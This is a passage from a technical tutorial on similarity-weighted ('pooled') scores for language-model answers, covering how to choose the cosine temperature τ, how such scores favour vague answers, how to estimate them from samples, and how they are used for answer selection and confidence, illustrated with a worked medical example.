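which equals ½ at the cosine m and is steeper for larger α. With m = 0.79 and α = 24.4, it gives "children's doctor" a weight of 0.90 towards "pediatrician" and "family doctor" 0.10. After dividing by the curve's value at a cosine of 1, so that identical texts count in full, "pediatrician" scores 0.62, close to the true 0.60. But "family doctor" scores 0.46 instead of 0.35, because its cosine of 0.80 with "children's doctor" falls on the steep part of the curve. The sigmoid also has two parameters to fit instead of one, and it can't help where a wrong answer has a higher cosine than a paraphrase.

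The tester can also assign weights by category instead of using a curve. Leinster and Meckes give an example from taxonomy, where two species of the same genus have a similarity of 0.8, two of the same family 0.5, and all other pairs 0. A judge model could similarly sort pairs of answers into grades, such as "same answer", "same answer with an added detail" and "different answer". The tester would need to choose a weight for each grade.

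### Vague answers

A high τ can also favour vague answers over specific ones. The ranking then depends on average cosine similarity, which is highest for answers near the middle of everything the model might say, and vague answers are often closer to the middle.

Suppose the tester also scores "a doctor", which the model in the medical example never outputs, and its cosines are 0.86 with "pediatrician", 0.85 with "paediatrician", 0.90 with both "children's doctor" and "family doctor", and 0.82 with "surgeon". The average cosine for "a doctor" is then 0.875, higher than 0.853 for "pediatrician" and 0.810 for "family doctor".

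| τ | "pediatrician" | "family doctor" | "a doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

As τ rises, "a doctor" starts to score higher than "family doctor" at about 0.16 and higher than "pediatrician" at about 0.45. The parents asked which doctor to see, and "a doctor", the top answer at τ = 1, does not tell them.

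Leinster describes a community in which the same thing happens. One species counts as identical to each of two others, but those two count as completely different from each other. If the first species makes up 2% of the community and the others 49% each, its ordinariness is 1 and theirs is 0.51, so the rarest species is the most ordinary.

One safeguard is to score only answers that the model outputs. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes minimum Bayes risk decoding this way, as choosing the most central of the sampled outputs. This safeguard excludes "a doctor" only if the model never outputs it. At τ = 1, one "a doctor" in a thousand samples would change the winner. Similarly, in Leinster's community, a diversity measure based on the most ordinary species present jumps from 1 to 2 when the middle species disappears,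 however rare it was.

Borgeaud and Emerson mention dialogue systems whose most likely reply can be a vague "I don't know", even when most of the probability is on longer, informative replies. In their test on image captions, the asymmetric measures of word overlap produced longer captions than the standard search method, while cosine similarity produced slightly shorter ones. For one photograph, a measure of shared word pairs produced "a black and white photo of a man sitting on a bench", although the most probable caption, "a couple of people that are sitting on a bench", was nearly three times as likely.

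Leaving out the temperature doesn't avoid the problem. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* uses the weight (1 + cos)/2 because it needs no temperature tuning. In a pooled score, this weight would always produce the same ranking as a very large τ, because the score would equal (1 + average cosine)/2. "A doctor" would score highest, at 0.94, followed by "pediatrician" at 0.93 and "family doctor" at 0.91. The published method also still requires someone to choose a fixed cosine threshold, set at 0.65, for forming clusters.

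The simplest way to keep pooled scores from favoring vague answers is to keep τ low and test a few deliberately vague ones. If "a doctor" or "it depends" scores nearly as high as the specific answers, τ is too high for the task.

### Fitting τ on labelled pairs

Labelled pairs of answers can settle the choice between a τ that neglects paraphrases and one that lets in wrong answers. Ideally, the weight at each cosine would equal the share of pairs at that cosine that people label as the same answer. The shortfall from paraphrases and the leakage from wrong answers would then balance on average. A curve with one parameter can rarely match those shares everywhere, but a tester can find the closest fit by minimising

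Σ (ℓᵢ − exp((cosᵢ − 1)/τ))²,

where ℓᵢ is 1 if people labelled pair i as the same answer and 0 if they labelled it as different.

The procedure can reuse most of the work that went into choosing the encoder.

1. **Collect realistic pairs.** Pair each answer that needs a score with outputs sampled at T = 1, and label the pairs with the question in view. Keep the hand-made hard cases for checking, because they would make wrong answers look closer than they usually are. Include some vague answers if they could be candidates.
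2. **Split the pairs by question.** Use about two thirds of the questions for fitting and the rest for checking, so that no question contributes to both.
3. **Calculate the range.** Use the 5th percentile of the same-answer cosines and the 95th percentile of the different-answer cosines. The most extreme pairs may just be labelling mistakes. If the range is empty, the fit will be a compromise, and the tester should know that before relying on it.
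4. **Fit τ.** Try about thirty values between 0.01 and 1, spaced by a constant ratio, and keep the one with the smallest error. If leakage matters more than missed paraphrases, give the different-answer pairs extra weight in the sum.
5. **Check the scores.** On the remaining questions, use the labels to estimate P for each answer and compare it with S(a). Report the leakage separately, because a score can match P by accident, as that of "pediatrician" does at τ = 0.2.
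6. **Fix τ before comparing models.** Otherwise it is easy to pick the value that gives the most pleasing result. Repeating the comparison at half and at twice the chosen τ shows whether the conclusion depends on it.

The medical example shows how much the choice of pairs matters. Leaving out "a doctor", seven pairs of different outputs include "pediatrician" or "family doctor". If the two pairs that match "pediatrician" with its synonyms are labelled as the same and the other five as different, the best τ is about 0.16. "Pediatrician" then scores 0.56 and "family doctor" 0.46, compared with true probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35. "A doctor" also scores 0.46. Adding the five pairs that involve "a doctor", all labelled as different, lowers the best τ to about 0.08. The scores fall to 0.46 for "pediatrician", 0.37 for "family doctor" and 0.22 for "a doctor". The vague answer is now well below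 the other two, but "pediatrician" loses much of the credit for its paraphrases.

A tester without labels can at least rule out values that are far too high. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) did this for a similar setting, the length scale that controls how far similarity spreads through a graph of related answers. They started with a graph with no connections, added connections step by step, and watched how quickly their uncertainty measure fell. If it dropped to almost zero after only a few connections, the length scale was too large. Settings chosen this way performed about as well as settings tuned on 100 labelled examples per dataset. The method doesn't identify the best of the remaining values, so they suggest picking one at random or using knowledge of the subject.

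An equivalent check for τ is to score answers against outputs for an unrelated question. Those outputs should almost never express the answer's meaning, so nearly all of the score is leakage. If every pair had a cosine of 0.52, the average Liu and Shu measured for BGE on Reddit comments, the leakage would be about 0.09 at τ = 0.2 and 0.62 at τ = 1. A low score shows only that unrelated texts contribute little leakage. Wrong answers to the same question have higher cosines, and ruling out leakage from them requires labels.

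### Rechecking τ when the encoder changes

A value of τ fitted for one encoder can be badly wrong for another. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared the cosines of six encoders with human ratings of sentence similarity, rescaled to 0–1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.70 to 0.76 for three of the encoders, including all-mpnet-base-v2. The average was 0.63 for BGE and only about 0.2 for E5 and GTE.

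At τ = 0.2, a cosine of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.37 with any encoder. Of Tacheny's test pairs, 17.5% had a cosine of at least 0.8 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 82.6% did with E5, although people rated only 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. A tester who switched from all-mpnet-base-v2 to E5 without changing τ would see most scores rise sharply, even though the language model had not changed.

Tacheny fits a separate rising curve for each encoder to convert its cosines into expected human ratings. He tried a sigmoid and two more flexible curves, fitting them on 5,749 rated sentence pairs and testing them on 1,379 others. The average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair fell from 0.18 to between 0.07 and 0.08, with little difference between the three curves. Part of the gap remained because two encoders given the same two pairs ranked them in opposite orders 8% to 15% of the time,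 which no rising curve can correct. Refitting τ has the same limitation, so switching encoders may change the order of some answers even if the new τ is well chosen.

The curves didn't transfer to ratings collected under different instructions. On a dataset where people had rated how related two sentences were, the curve for all-mpnet-base-v2 raised the average error from the raw cosine's 0.04 to 0.11. For E5, the curve still helped, reducing the error from 0.25 to about 0.10. Tacheny suspects the cause is the difference between similarity and relatedness, but the datasets also contain different sentences. Public similarity ratings are a poor substitute for labels from the task, because two sentences about the same fever can rightly be rated as very similar even if they recommend different doctors.

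The labels don't depend on the encoder, so a tester who changes encoders can keep them. The tester then embeds the same pairs again, recalculates the range, refits τ and repeats the check on the held-out questions. Scores from different encoders aren't comparable, even after refitting, so the tester also has to rescore any earlier results that will be compared with new ones.

### Published tests of the temperature

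Two studies of uncertainty measures found that varying a temperature made little difference, but neither result means that τ is unimportant for pooled scores.

Nguyen and colleagues sample n answers a₁, …, aₙ to a question and calculate its uncertainty as

U = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ),

where f is the similarity of two answers. This is closely related to the pooled score. Taking a factor of exp(1/τ) out of the inner sum leaves exp((f − 1)/τ), the usual similarity weight with f in place of the cosine. The inner sum is therefore n × exp(1/τ) times the average weight, which estimates the pooled score of aᵢ. For a fixed n and τ, the extra factors shift every question's uncertainty by the same amount. The measure thus ranks questions by the average logarithm of their answers' pooled scores.

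The table shows how well it picked out wrong or poor answers. The rows for questions give the AUROC, while those for summaries and translations use a scale on which 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

| Model and task | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 | τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Phi-3-mini, questions | 0.832 | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.834 |
| Phi-3-mini, summaries | 0.634 | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
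| Phi-3-mini, translations | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

No row varies by more than 0.006. A version that also uses the model's token probabilities was just as stable. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method isn't sensitive to τ, and they set τ to 1 by default.

However, they measured similarity by word overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, not by embeddings. At τ = 1 every weight lies between 0.37 and 1, and at τ = 100 between 0.99 and 1. As they point out, the measure behaves like an average similarity when τ is large, so the higher settings give nearly the same measure. The lowest setting was 0.1, so the test doesn't cover values such as 0.05, at which an embedding-based score separates close paraphrases from other answers on the same topic.

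More importantly, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the medical example, "pediatrician" leads "family doctor" by 0.49 to 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and by 0.9985 to 0.9981 at τ = 100. The order is the same, so a measure based on order doesn't distinguish the two settings in this example. But an application that shows an answer only if its score exceeds 0.5 would withhold both answers at τ = 0.1 and accept either at τ = 100. Anyone who reads the score as a degree of confidence, or compares it with a fixed threshold, needs evidence about the values themselves.

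The AUROC in these experiments shows whether the measure separates questions the model answers well from those it answers badly. It can stay stable while the top answer to a single question changes. Between τ = 0.1 and τ = 1, "a doctor" goes from last place to first.

Duan and colleagues use a temperature t that works differently. They calculate the uncertainty of a sampled answer s as

−log(p(s|x) + (1/t) Σ g(s, s′) p(s′|x)),

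where the sum runs over the other sampled answers s′, and g is a similarity between 0 and 1. The temperature multiplies the whole pooled term, so it sets how much the other answers count in total. It has no effect on how much a close paraphrase counts relative to a distant answer, which is what τ controls.

As t grows, the pooled term approaches zero, leaving only the probability of the exact wording. With the assumed cosines as g, t = 10 gives "pediatrician" 0.36 and "family doctor" 0.40 inside the logarithm, so "family doctor", the more common single wording, scores higher. At t = 1 the values are 0.85 and 0.81, so "pediatrician" scores higher.

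Duan and colleagues tried t = 0.001, 1 and 10 on four combinations of model and dataset. Between 0.001 and 1, the AUROC of their full method changed by at most 0.002. At t = 10 it was about 0.01 lower than at 0.001 in every case, for example 0.743 instead of 0.753 for OPT-13b on conversational questions. This weakly suggests that pooling helps, since t = 10 reduces its influence. However, the same table shows results for a simpler method varying by up to 0.006 across the values of t, even though that method's formula doesn't contain t. Either the table is mislabeled or differences of this size mean little.

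The default t = 0.001 multiplies the pooled term by 1,000, so the answer's own probability has almost no effect. Setting τ to 0.001 in a pooled score would do the reverse, reducing the score to exact matching.

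## Estimating the score from samples

The pooled score is a sum over every output a model could produce. There are too many to list, so a tester has to estimate the score from sampled replies. The medical example has only five possible outputs, with assumed probabilities, so its exact scores are known. At τ = 0.05 they are 0.41 for "pediatrician" and 0.35 for "family doctor". Comparing estimates with these values shows the error of each method.

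### Averaging the similarity weights

The basic estimator draws n outputs y₁, …, yₙ at T = 1 and averages their similarity weights to the answer:

Ŝ(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(a,yᵢ).

Suppose ten draws produce "family doctor" four times, "pediatrician" three times, "paediatrician" twice and "children's doctor" once. Their weights towards "pediatrician" add up to 4.2, so the estimate is 0.42. Another batch might contain "family doctor" five times, "pediatrician" twice and the other three answers once each, which would give an estimate of 0.27.

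The estimator is unbiased, meaning its expected value equals the true score. Each draw is the output y with probability p(y|x), so the expected weight of one draw is Σ p(y|x) · k(a,y), which is the definition of S(a). Averaging n draws leaves the expectation unchanged.

The typical error of a single batch also follows from the definitions. Weights lie between 0 and 1, so squaring a weight never increases it, and the average squared weight is at most S. The variance of one weight is its average square minus the square of its average, which is at most S − S² = S(1 − S). The standard error of the estimate is therefore at most

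√(S(1 − S)/n).

This bound is largest at S = 0.5, where it is 0.16 for ten samples. For "pediatrician", the actual standard error with ten samples is 0.14, a little below the bound, because partial weights such as 0.55 vary less than weights of 0 and 1 would.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the estimate's error for any output distribution. With n samples, the probability that the estimate misses by t or more is at most 2exp(−2nt²). For 95% confidence, this requires n = ln(40)/(2t²) samples, which is 185 for a margin of ±0.1 and 738 for ±0.05. These counts are conservative. The usual normal approximation gives about 96 and 384 even at S = 0.5, where it requires the most samples.

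| Samples | Largest standard error | 95% margin by Hoeffding | Chance of missing a meaning with probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | ±0.43 | 60% |
| 30 | 0.09 | ±0.25 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.05 | ±0.14 | 0.6% |
| 185 | 0.04 | ±0.10 | under 0.01% |
| 738 | 0.02 | ±0.05 | practically 0 |

These figures apply to one answer to one question. An average over many questions needs far fewer samples per question, because the errors partly cancel. With 500 questions and ten samples each, the sampling error of the average score is at most 0.16/√500, or about 0.007.

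### Comparing two answers on the same samples

To find out which of two answers, a and b, scores higher, a tester can draw one batch of samples y and average the differences k(a,y) − k(b,y). For the same total number of model calls, this is at least as precise as drawing a separate batch for each answer, and much more precise when k(a,y) and k(b,y) rise and fall together.

The table gives the number of outputs at which the gap between two scores reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence.

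| Answers compared | True gap | One shared batch | Two separate batches, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pediatrician" and "paediatrician" | 0.056 | 115 | 805 |
| "pediatrician" and "family doctor" | 0.057 | 820 | 970 |

The gaps are nearly the same size, but sharing a batch saves far more in the first comparison. "Family doctor" counts for almost nothing towards either spelling, so how often it appears barely affects the difference. In the second comparison, an extra "family doctor" raises one score and takes the place of a reply that might have raised the other.

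Two different models each need their own batch, so a comparison between models can't save samples this way.

### Rare meanings

The model in the medical example answers "surgeon" with probability 0.05. Ten samples all miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and it takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

When an answer is missing from a batch, exact matching scores it zero, but soft weights still give it a positive score through leakage from other answers. At τ = 0.2, each "pediatrician" in the batch adds a weight of 0.11 towards "surgeon", and each "family doctor" adds 0.14. A batch containing only these two answers would give "surgeon" a score between 0.11 and 0.14, more than twice its real probability. A tester should check whether any output in the batch has the answer's meaning or, better, look up p("surgeon"|x) if the model's probabilities are available.

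*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) examines how many meanings a small sample misses. In a simple model where the most common meaning is twice as probable as the second, three times as probable as the third and so on, ten samples miss an average of at least one meaning when there are five or more meanings.

McCabe and colleagues use an estimate from ecology, where the same problem arises with unseen species. If f₁ of the n outputs have a meaning that appears only once in the batch, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is 1 − f₁/n. With three such outputs among ten, estimated coverage is 0.7, which suggests that about 30% of the model's probability is on meanings not yet seen. The researchers also divide the number of observed meanings by the coverage to estimate the total number of meanings, so five observed meanings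 would imply about seven in total. Strictly, this division works only if all meanings are equally probable, because Good–Turing coverage is a share of probability, not of the number of meanings.

### Logarithms and answers taken from the batch

Several uncertainty measures use the logarithm of a pooled score, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is biased downwards. The logarithm is steeper at low values, so an underestimate lowers it by more than an equal overestimate raises it. If a true score of 0.4 is estimated as 0.3 half the time and 0.5 the other half, the average estimate is correct, but the average logarithm corresponds to a score of 0.387. For "pediatrician" with ten samples, the bias in the logarithm is roughly −0.055, equivalent to a score about 5% too low. The bias is inversely proportional to the number of samples, but it is larger for rare answers. With exact matching,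 an answer that matches none of the samples gets an estimated score of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

An error in the opposite direction occurs when the program scores an answer against the batch that the answer came from. The answer then counts as its own neighbour with a weight of 1, which raises the expected estimate from S to S + (1 − S)/n. For an answer with a true score of 0.05 and a batch of ten, the expected estimate is 0.145, nearly three times the true score. The formula that Nguyen and colleagues use includes this extra term. Averaging over only the other n − 1 outputs removes it. A reference answer chosen in advance doesn't have this problem, even if the model also produces it.

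Self-counting also affects semantic entropy, −Σ p(c|x) log p(c|x), which is high when a model spreads its probability over many semantic clusters. The standard estimate counts each output towards its own cluster, so ten outputs cannot give an entropy above log 10. McCabe and colleagues compared estimates from ten samples with a reference value computed from 100 samples and the model's own probabilities. The ten-sample estimates were too low on average. On a set of biomedical questions, their mean squared error was 1.6 to 2.0, depending on the model. Correcting for unseen meanings reduced it to between 0.7 and 0.8.

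### Adding exact probabilities

The basic estimator needs only the text of the replies. If the model also provides token probabilities, the program can calculate part of the score exactly and sample only the rest:

Ŝ(a) = p(a|x) + (1/n) Σᵢ k(a,yᵢ), summed over the sampled outputs other than a.

The sample count n still includes copies of a, but the sum excludes their weights because p(a|x) already covers them. Including those weights would count the same probability twice and give "pediatrician" an expected score of 0.71 instead of 0.41. With the weights excluded, the estimate remains unbiased, and its standard error with ten samples falls from 0.14 to 0.07. The basic estimator would need more than 40 samples to match that.

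Duan and colleagues' formula also adds the answer's own probability separately, but it weights each sampled output by its probability instead of dividing by n. As written, the formula counts an output three times if the model produces it three times, so the program should remove duplicates first.

The same idea extends to any other wordings the tester knows about. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) test a version that starts with a few highly probable outputs and counts each at its exact probability. It then samples other outputs and divides the remaining probability equally among the samples. In the medical example, the two most probable outputs have a total probability of 0.65. With those two counted exactly and eight further samples, the standard error for "pediatrician" is only 0.03. This saves less sampling than it appears to, because getting eight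 other outputs takes about 23 draws if the program redraws whenever one of the two comes up again.

### Weighting distinct outputs by probability

A program can also do without random sampling. Beam search builds several outputs in parallel, one token at a time, and at each step keeps only the most probable partial outputs. This produces distinct outputs that tend to have high probabilities. Qiu and Miikkulainen use diverse beam search, which divides the search into groups and discourages later groups from repeating earlier ones. They then calculate semantic density as

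Σ p(y|x) · k(a,y) / Σ p(y|x), with both sums over the distinct outputs found.

The answer itself can be one of these outputs if its probability is known. It then counts at its actual probability instead of a fixed share of 1/n, which avoids the self-counting error described above.

Without the division, the sum over the outputs found is a lower bound on the pooled score, since any output the search missed could only add to it. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses the same reasoning to bound the probability of a semantic cluster. As with listed options, the missing outputs can add at most 1 − m, where m is the total probability of those found. In the medical example, if the search finds the three most probable outputs, m = 0.83 and the score of "pediatrician" lies between 0.40 and 0.57.

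Dividing by m gives a single number but introduces a bias. Here the result is 0.40/0.83 = 0.48, compared with a true score of 0.41. The bias equals

(1 − m) × (average weight of the outputs found − average weight of the outputs missed).

The averages are 0.48 and 0.06, so the bias is 0.17 × (0.48 − 0.06) = 0.07. Renormalizing treats the missing outputs as if they resembled the ones found. This makes scores too high for meanings that are common among the outputs found and too low for meanings that the search missed, such as "surgeon", which would score almost nothing. Repeating the search doesn't reduce the error, because it returns the same three outputs.

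Fadeeva and colleagues worked out when this bias is smaller than the random error of sampling. They estimate dissimilarity, which is one minus a pooled score, using an entailment model's probability as the similarity weight. Let δ be the size of the difference between the two averages, and σ the standard deviation of the weight of a random output. With n outputs from either method, beam search has the smaller mean squared error if

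(1 − m)δ < σ/√n.

They then simplify this to m > 1 − 1/(2√n), or 0.842 for ten outputs, and mistakenly describe it as sufficient for any distribution. The simplification replaces σ with its largest possible value, ½, but a smaller σ makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose beam search finds ten outputs that cover 0.85 of the probability and all have a weight of 1, while all other outputs have a weight of 0. Beam search then gives a score of 1 instead of 0.85, an error of 0.15, while ten random samples have a standard error of 0.11.

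The threshold m > n/(n + 1), or 0.91 for ten outputs, does hold for any distribution, because the difference between the two groups is itself a source of variance and makes σ² at least m(1 − m)δ². Only 22.7% of the trivia questions that Fadeeva and colleagues checked with a small model, Gemma 3 4B, met even the lower threshold of 0.842.

Beam search can do better below the threshold, and in their experiments it usually did. They measured how well dissimilarity picked out poor answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Averaged over six sets of questions, beam search raised the result for all six models, from 0.505 to 0.543 for one version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.477 to 0.478 for one version of Qwen 3 8B. The advantage was largest for short answers, where 30% to 50% of random samples repeated an earlier one, and became negligible for answers of around seven tokens. Mixing beam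 search with random samples, as described above, sometimes did better still.

Duplicate samples are wasteful only if the program knows each output's probability. Otherwise it must keep them, because the number of repeats is the only evidence of how probable an output is.

When the outputs are random samples, the program should either average all of them equally or weight each distinct output once by its probability. More probable outputs already appear more often in the sample, so weighting every copy by its probability would count that probability twice. In a large sample from the medical example, this double counting would give "family doctor" 0.47 and "pediatrician" 0.42, reversing their order.

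### Length normalization

Qiu and Miikkulainen apply length normalization to each output's probability, which changes the relative probabilities even of outputs of equal length. If two answers are both two tokens long and have probabilities 0.36 and 0.04, the first is nine times as probable. Length normalization takes their square roots, 0.6 and 0.2, so the ratio falls to 3. When the two values are rescaled to sum to 1, the less probable answer's share rises from 10% to 25%.

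Ciosek and colleagues call length normalization a heuristic and report results with and without it. Length normalization may improve a ranking, but the result no longer estimates the pooled score, no matter how many outputs the program finds.

### Sampling temperature and truncation

All estimators based on random samples work only if the outputs come from the distribution the tester wants to measure. Suppose each reply in the medical example is a single token. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares the five probabilities and rescales them, which raises "family doctor" from 0.35 to 0.47 and "pediatrician" from 0.30 to 0.34. The pooled scores become 0.47 and 0.42, the same reversal as when a program counts probabilities twice. Drawing more samples doesn't correct the error, because the estimate converges to the wrong value.

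Reweighting can correct for the temperature if the probabilities are available. Fadeeva and colleagues weight each sample by p(y|x)^(1 − 1/T), which undoes a temperature applied to whole outputs. Most programs instead apply the temperature at every token and rescale the probabilities each time, so the exact weight is p(y|x)/q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the product of the adjusted token probabilities. A few rare outputs can then get very large weights and make the estimate unstable. Sampling at T = 1 is simpler, and in these experiments no other temperature was consistently better.

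Truncated sampling is harder to correct. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches p. With single-token replies and p = 0.95, the top four answers in the medical example reach exactly 0.95, so the program never outputs "surgeon", and reweighting the samples can't recover it. Baldonado and colleagues used both cut-offs, with k = 40 and p = 0.95. Their results are a legitimate measure of the model as people would use it with those settings, but measuring the model's full distribution requires turning both cut-offs off.

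### How many samples are enough

Research on hallucination detection often uses about ten samples, and several studies found little benefit from more:

- Nguyen and colleagues found that their measure's AUROC levelled off at around ten outputs at low sampling temperatures. Temperatures of 0.5 and 2.0 both gave worse results than values in between.
- Qiu and Miikkulainen varied the number of distinct outputs from one to ten and found that four were usually enough.
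- Fadeeva and colleagues found that beam search levelled off at three to five outputs on trivia questions, while random sampling improved more slowly and stayed behind.
- Duan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.75 with five outputs, and more outputs continued to help.

All these results concern ranking, which can be accurate even when individual scores are far off. Suppose correct answers have a true score of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. With ten samples each, a correct answer gets the higher estimate about 99% of the time. But the 95% margin on the wrong answer's score is about ±0.28, so its estimate could easily be 0.1 or 0.5, which is far too imprecise to report as a probability.

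McCabe and colleagues' experiments show the same difference. Their estimate of the number of meanings was among the best measures for flagging incorrect replies, although it isn't an estimate of any answer's probability. They separately tested the accuracy of their entropy estimates by comparing them with the values from 100 samples.

Studies that need the distribution itself tend to use more samples. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, grouped programs that behave the same way and measured the entropy of the groups at different sample sizes. For GPT-4o on 175 programming problems, average entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with 30, then grew much more slowly up to 50, so they chose 30. Baldonado and colleagues also ran their model 30 times per input.

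The average entropy can be stable even when individual probabilities are inaccurate. With 30 samples, the standard error of a single group's probability can still be 0.09. Some of the early rise in entropy is automatic, because five programs can form at most five groups.

### Cost and adaptive sampling

Scoring one answer with the basic estimator takes n model calls, n + 1 embeddings and n cosine calculations. Each further answer to the same question takes only one more embedding and n more cosine calculations. Generating the replies usually takes the most compute. At 738 samples per question, a test with 500 questions needs 369,000 replies.

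An entailment model adds one call per output, or two if the program checks both directions, as Qiu and Miikkulainen's method does. Comparing every output with every other means scoring 45 pairs for ten outputs and 435 for 30. In a timing test by Duan and colleagues, generating five replies took 5.28 seconds, and computing semantic entropy from them added 1.50 seconds.

Drawing more samples for uncertain questions than for others reduces the total number needed. When all weights are 0 or 1, a standard error of 0.05 requires 100 samples if the score is 0.5 but only 19 if it is 0.95. The score isn't known in advance, and stopping as soon as the replies agree is risky because a meaning with probability 0.8 has an 11% chance of appearing in all of the first ten samples, which would make the estimated variance zero.

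Ciosek and colleagues estimate semantic entropy by starting from a prior belief about how models spread their probability over meanings. They update it after each sample, using lower bounds from the output probabilities, and stop sampling once the uncertainty about the entropy is small enough. Ten identical replies narrow the belief but leave some uncertainty. Their method needed 59% as many samples as earlier estimators to detect hallucinations equally well. That figure is based on AUROC, which measures ranking, so a tester who needs an accurate pooled score should set the stopping rule by the standard error of that score.

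## Using the score for selection, confidence and evaluation

An application can use pooled scores to choose which answer to show, to decide whether to trust it, or to flag questions on which the model is uncertain. These uses require only the model's own outputs. A tester who also has a reference answer can measure how well the model predicts that answer.

### Choosing among sampled answers

To choose an answer, the program samples n outputs, scores each one against the whole batch, and returns the output yᵢ with the largest

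Ŝ(yᵢ) = (1/n) Σⱼ k(yᵢ,yⱼ).

In the earlier medical example, the ten draws contained "family doctor" four times and "pediatrician" three times, so counting exact strings picks "family doctor". Pooling at τ = 0.05 picks "pediatrician" by 0.42 to 0.40, but that lead is well within the sampling error of ten draws. Each output's score includes its similarity to itself, which adds the same 1/n to every candidate and so can't change the choice.

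In the image-caption experiment by Borgeaud and Emerson, choosing captions this way beat choosing the most probable caption. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, tested a hard-clustering version on question answering. They sampled ten answers, grouped them by meaning with an entailment model, and took the final answer from the cluster with the highest confidence. Earlier studies had usually taken the final answer from a separate run that always picks the most probable token, and used the random samples only to measure uncertainty.

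The table shows how well semantic entropy separated right final answers from wrong ones under the two procedures. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B, and each cluster's confidence was its share of the samples.

| Questions | AUROC, answer from the top cluster | AUROC, answer from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.853 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 0.769 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.780 | 0.707 |

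The uncertainty measure fits the answer better when both come from the same clusters, but this doesn't mean the chosen answers are right more often. The marking was also lenient, because Lamb and colleagues took up to four answers from the top cluster and counted the choice as correct if any of them matched the reference.

Some cluster scores are unsafe for selection. Three of the seven that Lamb and colleagues tried multiply the length-normalised probabilities of a cluster's members instead of adding them, then combine the product with the cluster's size. The simplest multiplies the product by the size. If every answer has a normalised probability of 0.5, a cluster of four scores 4 × 0.5⁴ = 0.25, which is lower than the 0.5 for a single stray answer. Lamb and colleagues report that choosing answers by two of these scores lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, and the multiplication probably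 explains why.

### Confidence in one answer

An application can also use S(a) as its confidence in the answer a and show the answer only if the score exceeds a threshold. Qiu and Miikkulainen's Semantic Density is a closely related measure that has been tested extensively. It is the average weight of the distinct outputs that a search finds, where each output counts in proportion to its length-normalised probability.

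The weight is 1 for equivalent answers, ½ for unrelated ones and 0 for contradictory ones. In theory it depends on the cosine between two embeddings, but Qiu and Miikkulainen don't compute any embeddings. They give an entailment model both answers, each with the question in front, and it returns the probabilities e, u and c that the answers are equivalent, unrelated or contradictory. The expected weight is

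k = 1 − c − u/2 = e + u/2.

If e = 0.7, u = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the weight is 0.8. Qiu and Miikkulainen preferred an entailment model because they consider most embedding models poor at measuring similarity, and because an encoder can't embed an answer in the context of its question. Their results therefore support graded weights, but aren't evidence for or against weights based on cosines.

Giving unrelated answers half weight changes what the values mean. If a share E of the probability is on equivalent answers and a share U on unrelated ones, Semantic Density is E + U/2. The same support for an answer can then produce very different values:

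| Share on equivalent answers | Density if the rest contradicts | Density if the rest is unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Because unrelated answers add to the score, they can also reverse the order of two answers. An answer with a share of 0.5 and unrelated rivals gets 0.75, while one with a share of 0.7 and contradictory rivals gets 0.70. In the medical example, the density of "pediatrician" depends on whether the entailment model classifies "family doctor" as a contradiction or just a different statement. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest setting a fixed threshold to catch unreliable answers, but a threshold of 0.7 would accept some answers with a share of only 0.4. Using e alone as the weight avoids these problems, because unrelated answers then add nothing to the score.

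Qiu and Miikkulainen compared Semantic Density with six other measures on seven models and four sets of questions. It had the highest AUROC in 26 of the 28 combinations, counting one tie. Averaged over all 28, the results were:

| Measure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic Density | 0.774 |
| Average similarity to the other answers, ignoring their probabilities | 0.738 |
| Length-normalised probability of the exact wording | 0.695 |
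| Semantic entropy | 0.622 |

The comparison with semantic entropy isn't quite fair, because the test used each measure to score up to ten different answers to the same question, and semantic entropy gives them all the same value. The other two comparisons are more informative. Taking similar answers into account helped considerably, and most of the gain remained even without the model's probabilities. Semantic Density lost in two combinations, both times to the measure that ignores probabilities, and Qiu and Miikkulainen found that the model's probabilities were badly calibrated in both.

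A confidence measure is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. AUROC doesn't test this, so Lamb and colleagues also measured the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers. For cluster-based confidence, the gap was large on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the models had to answer from memory, but already small on SQuAD, where the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

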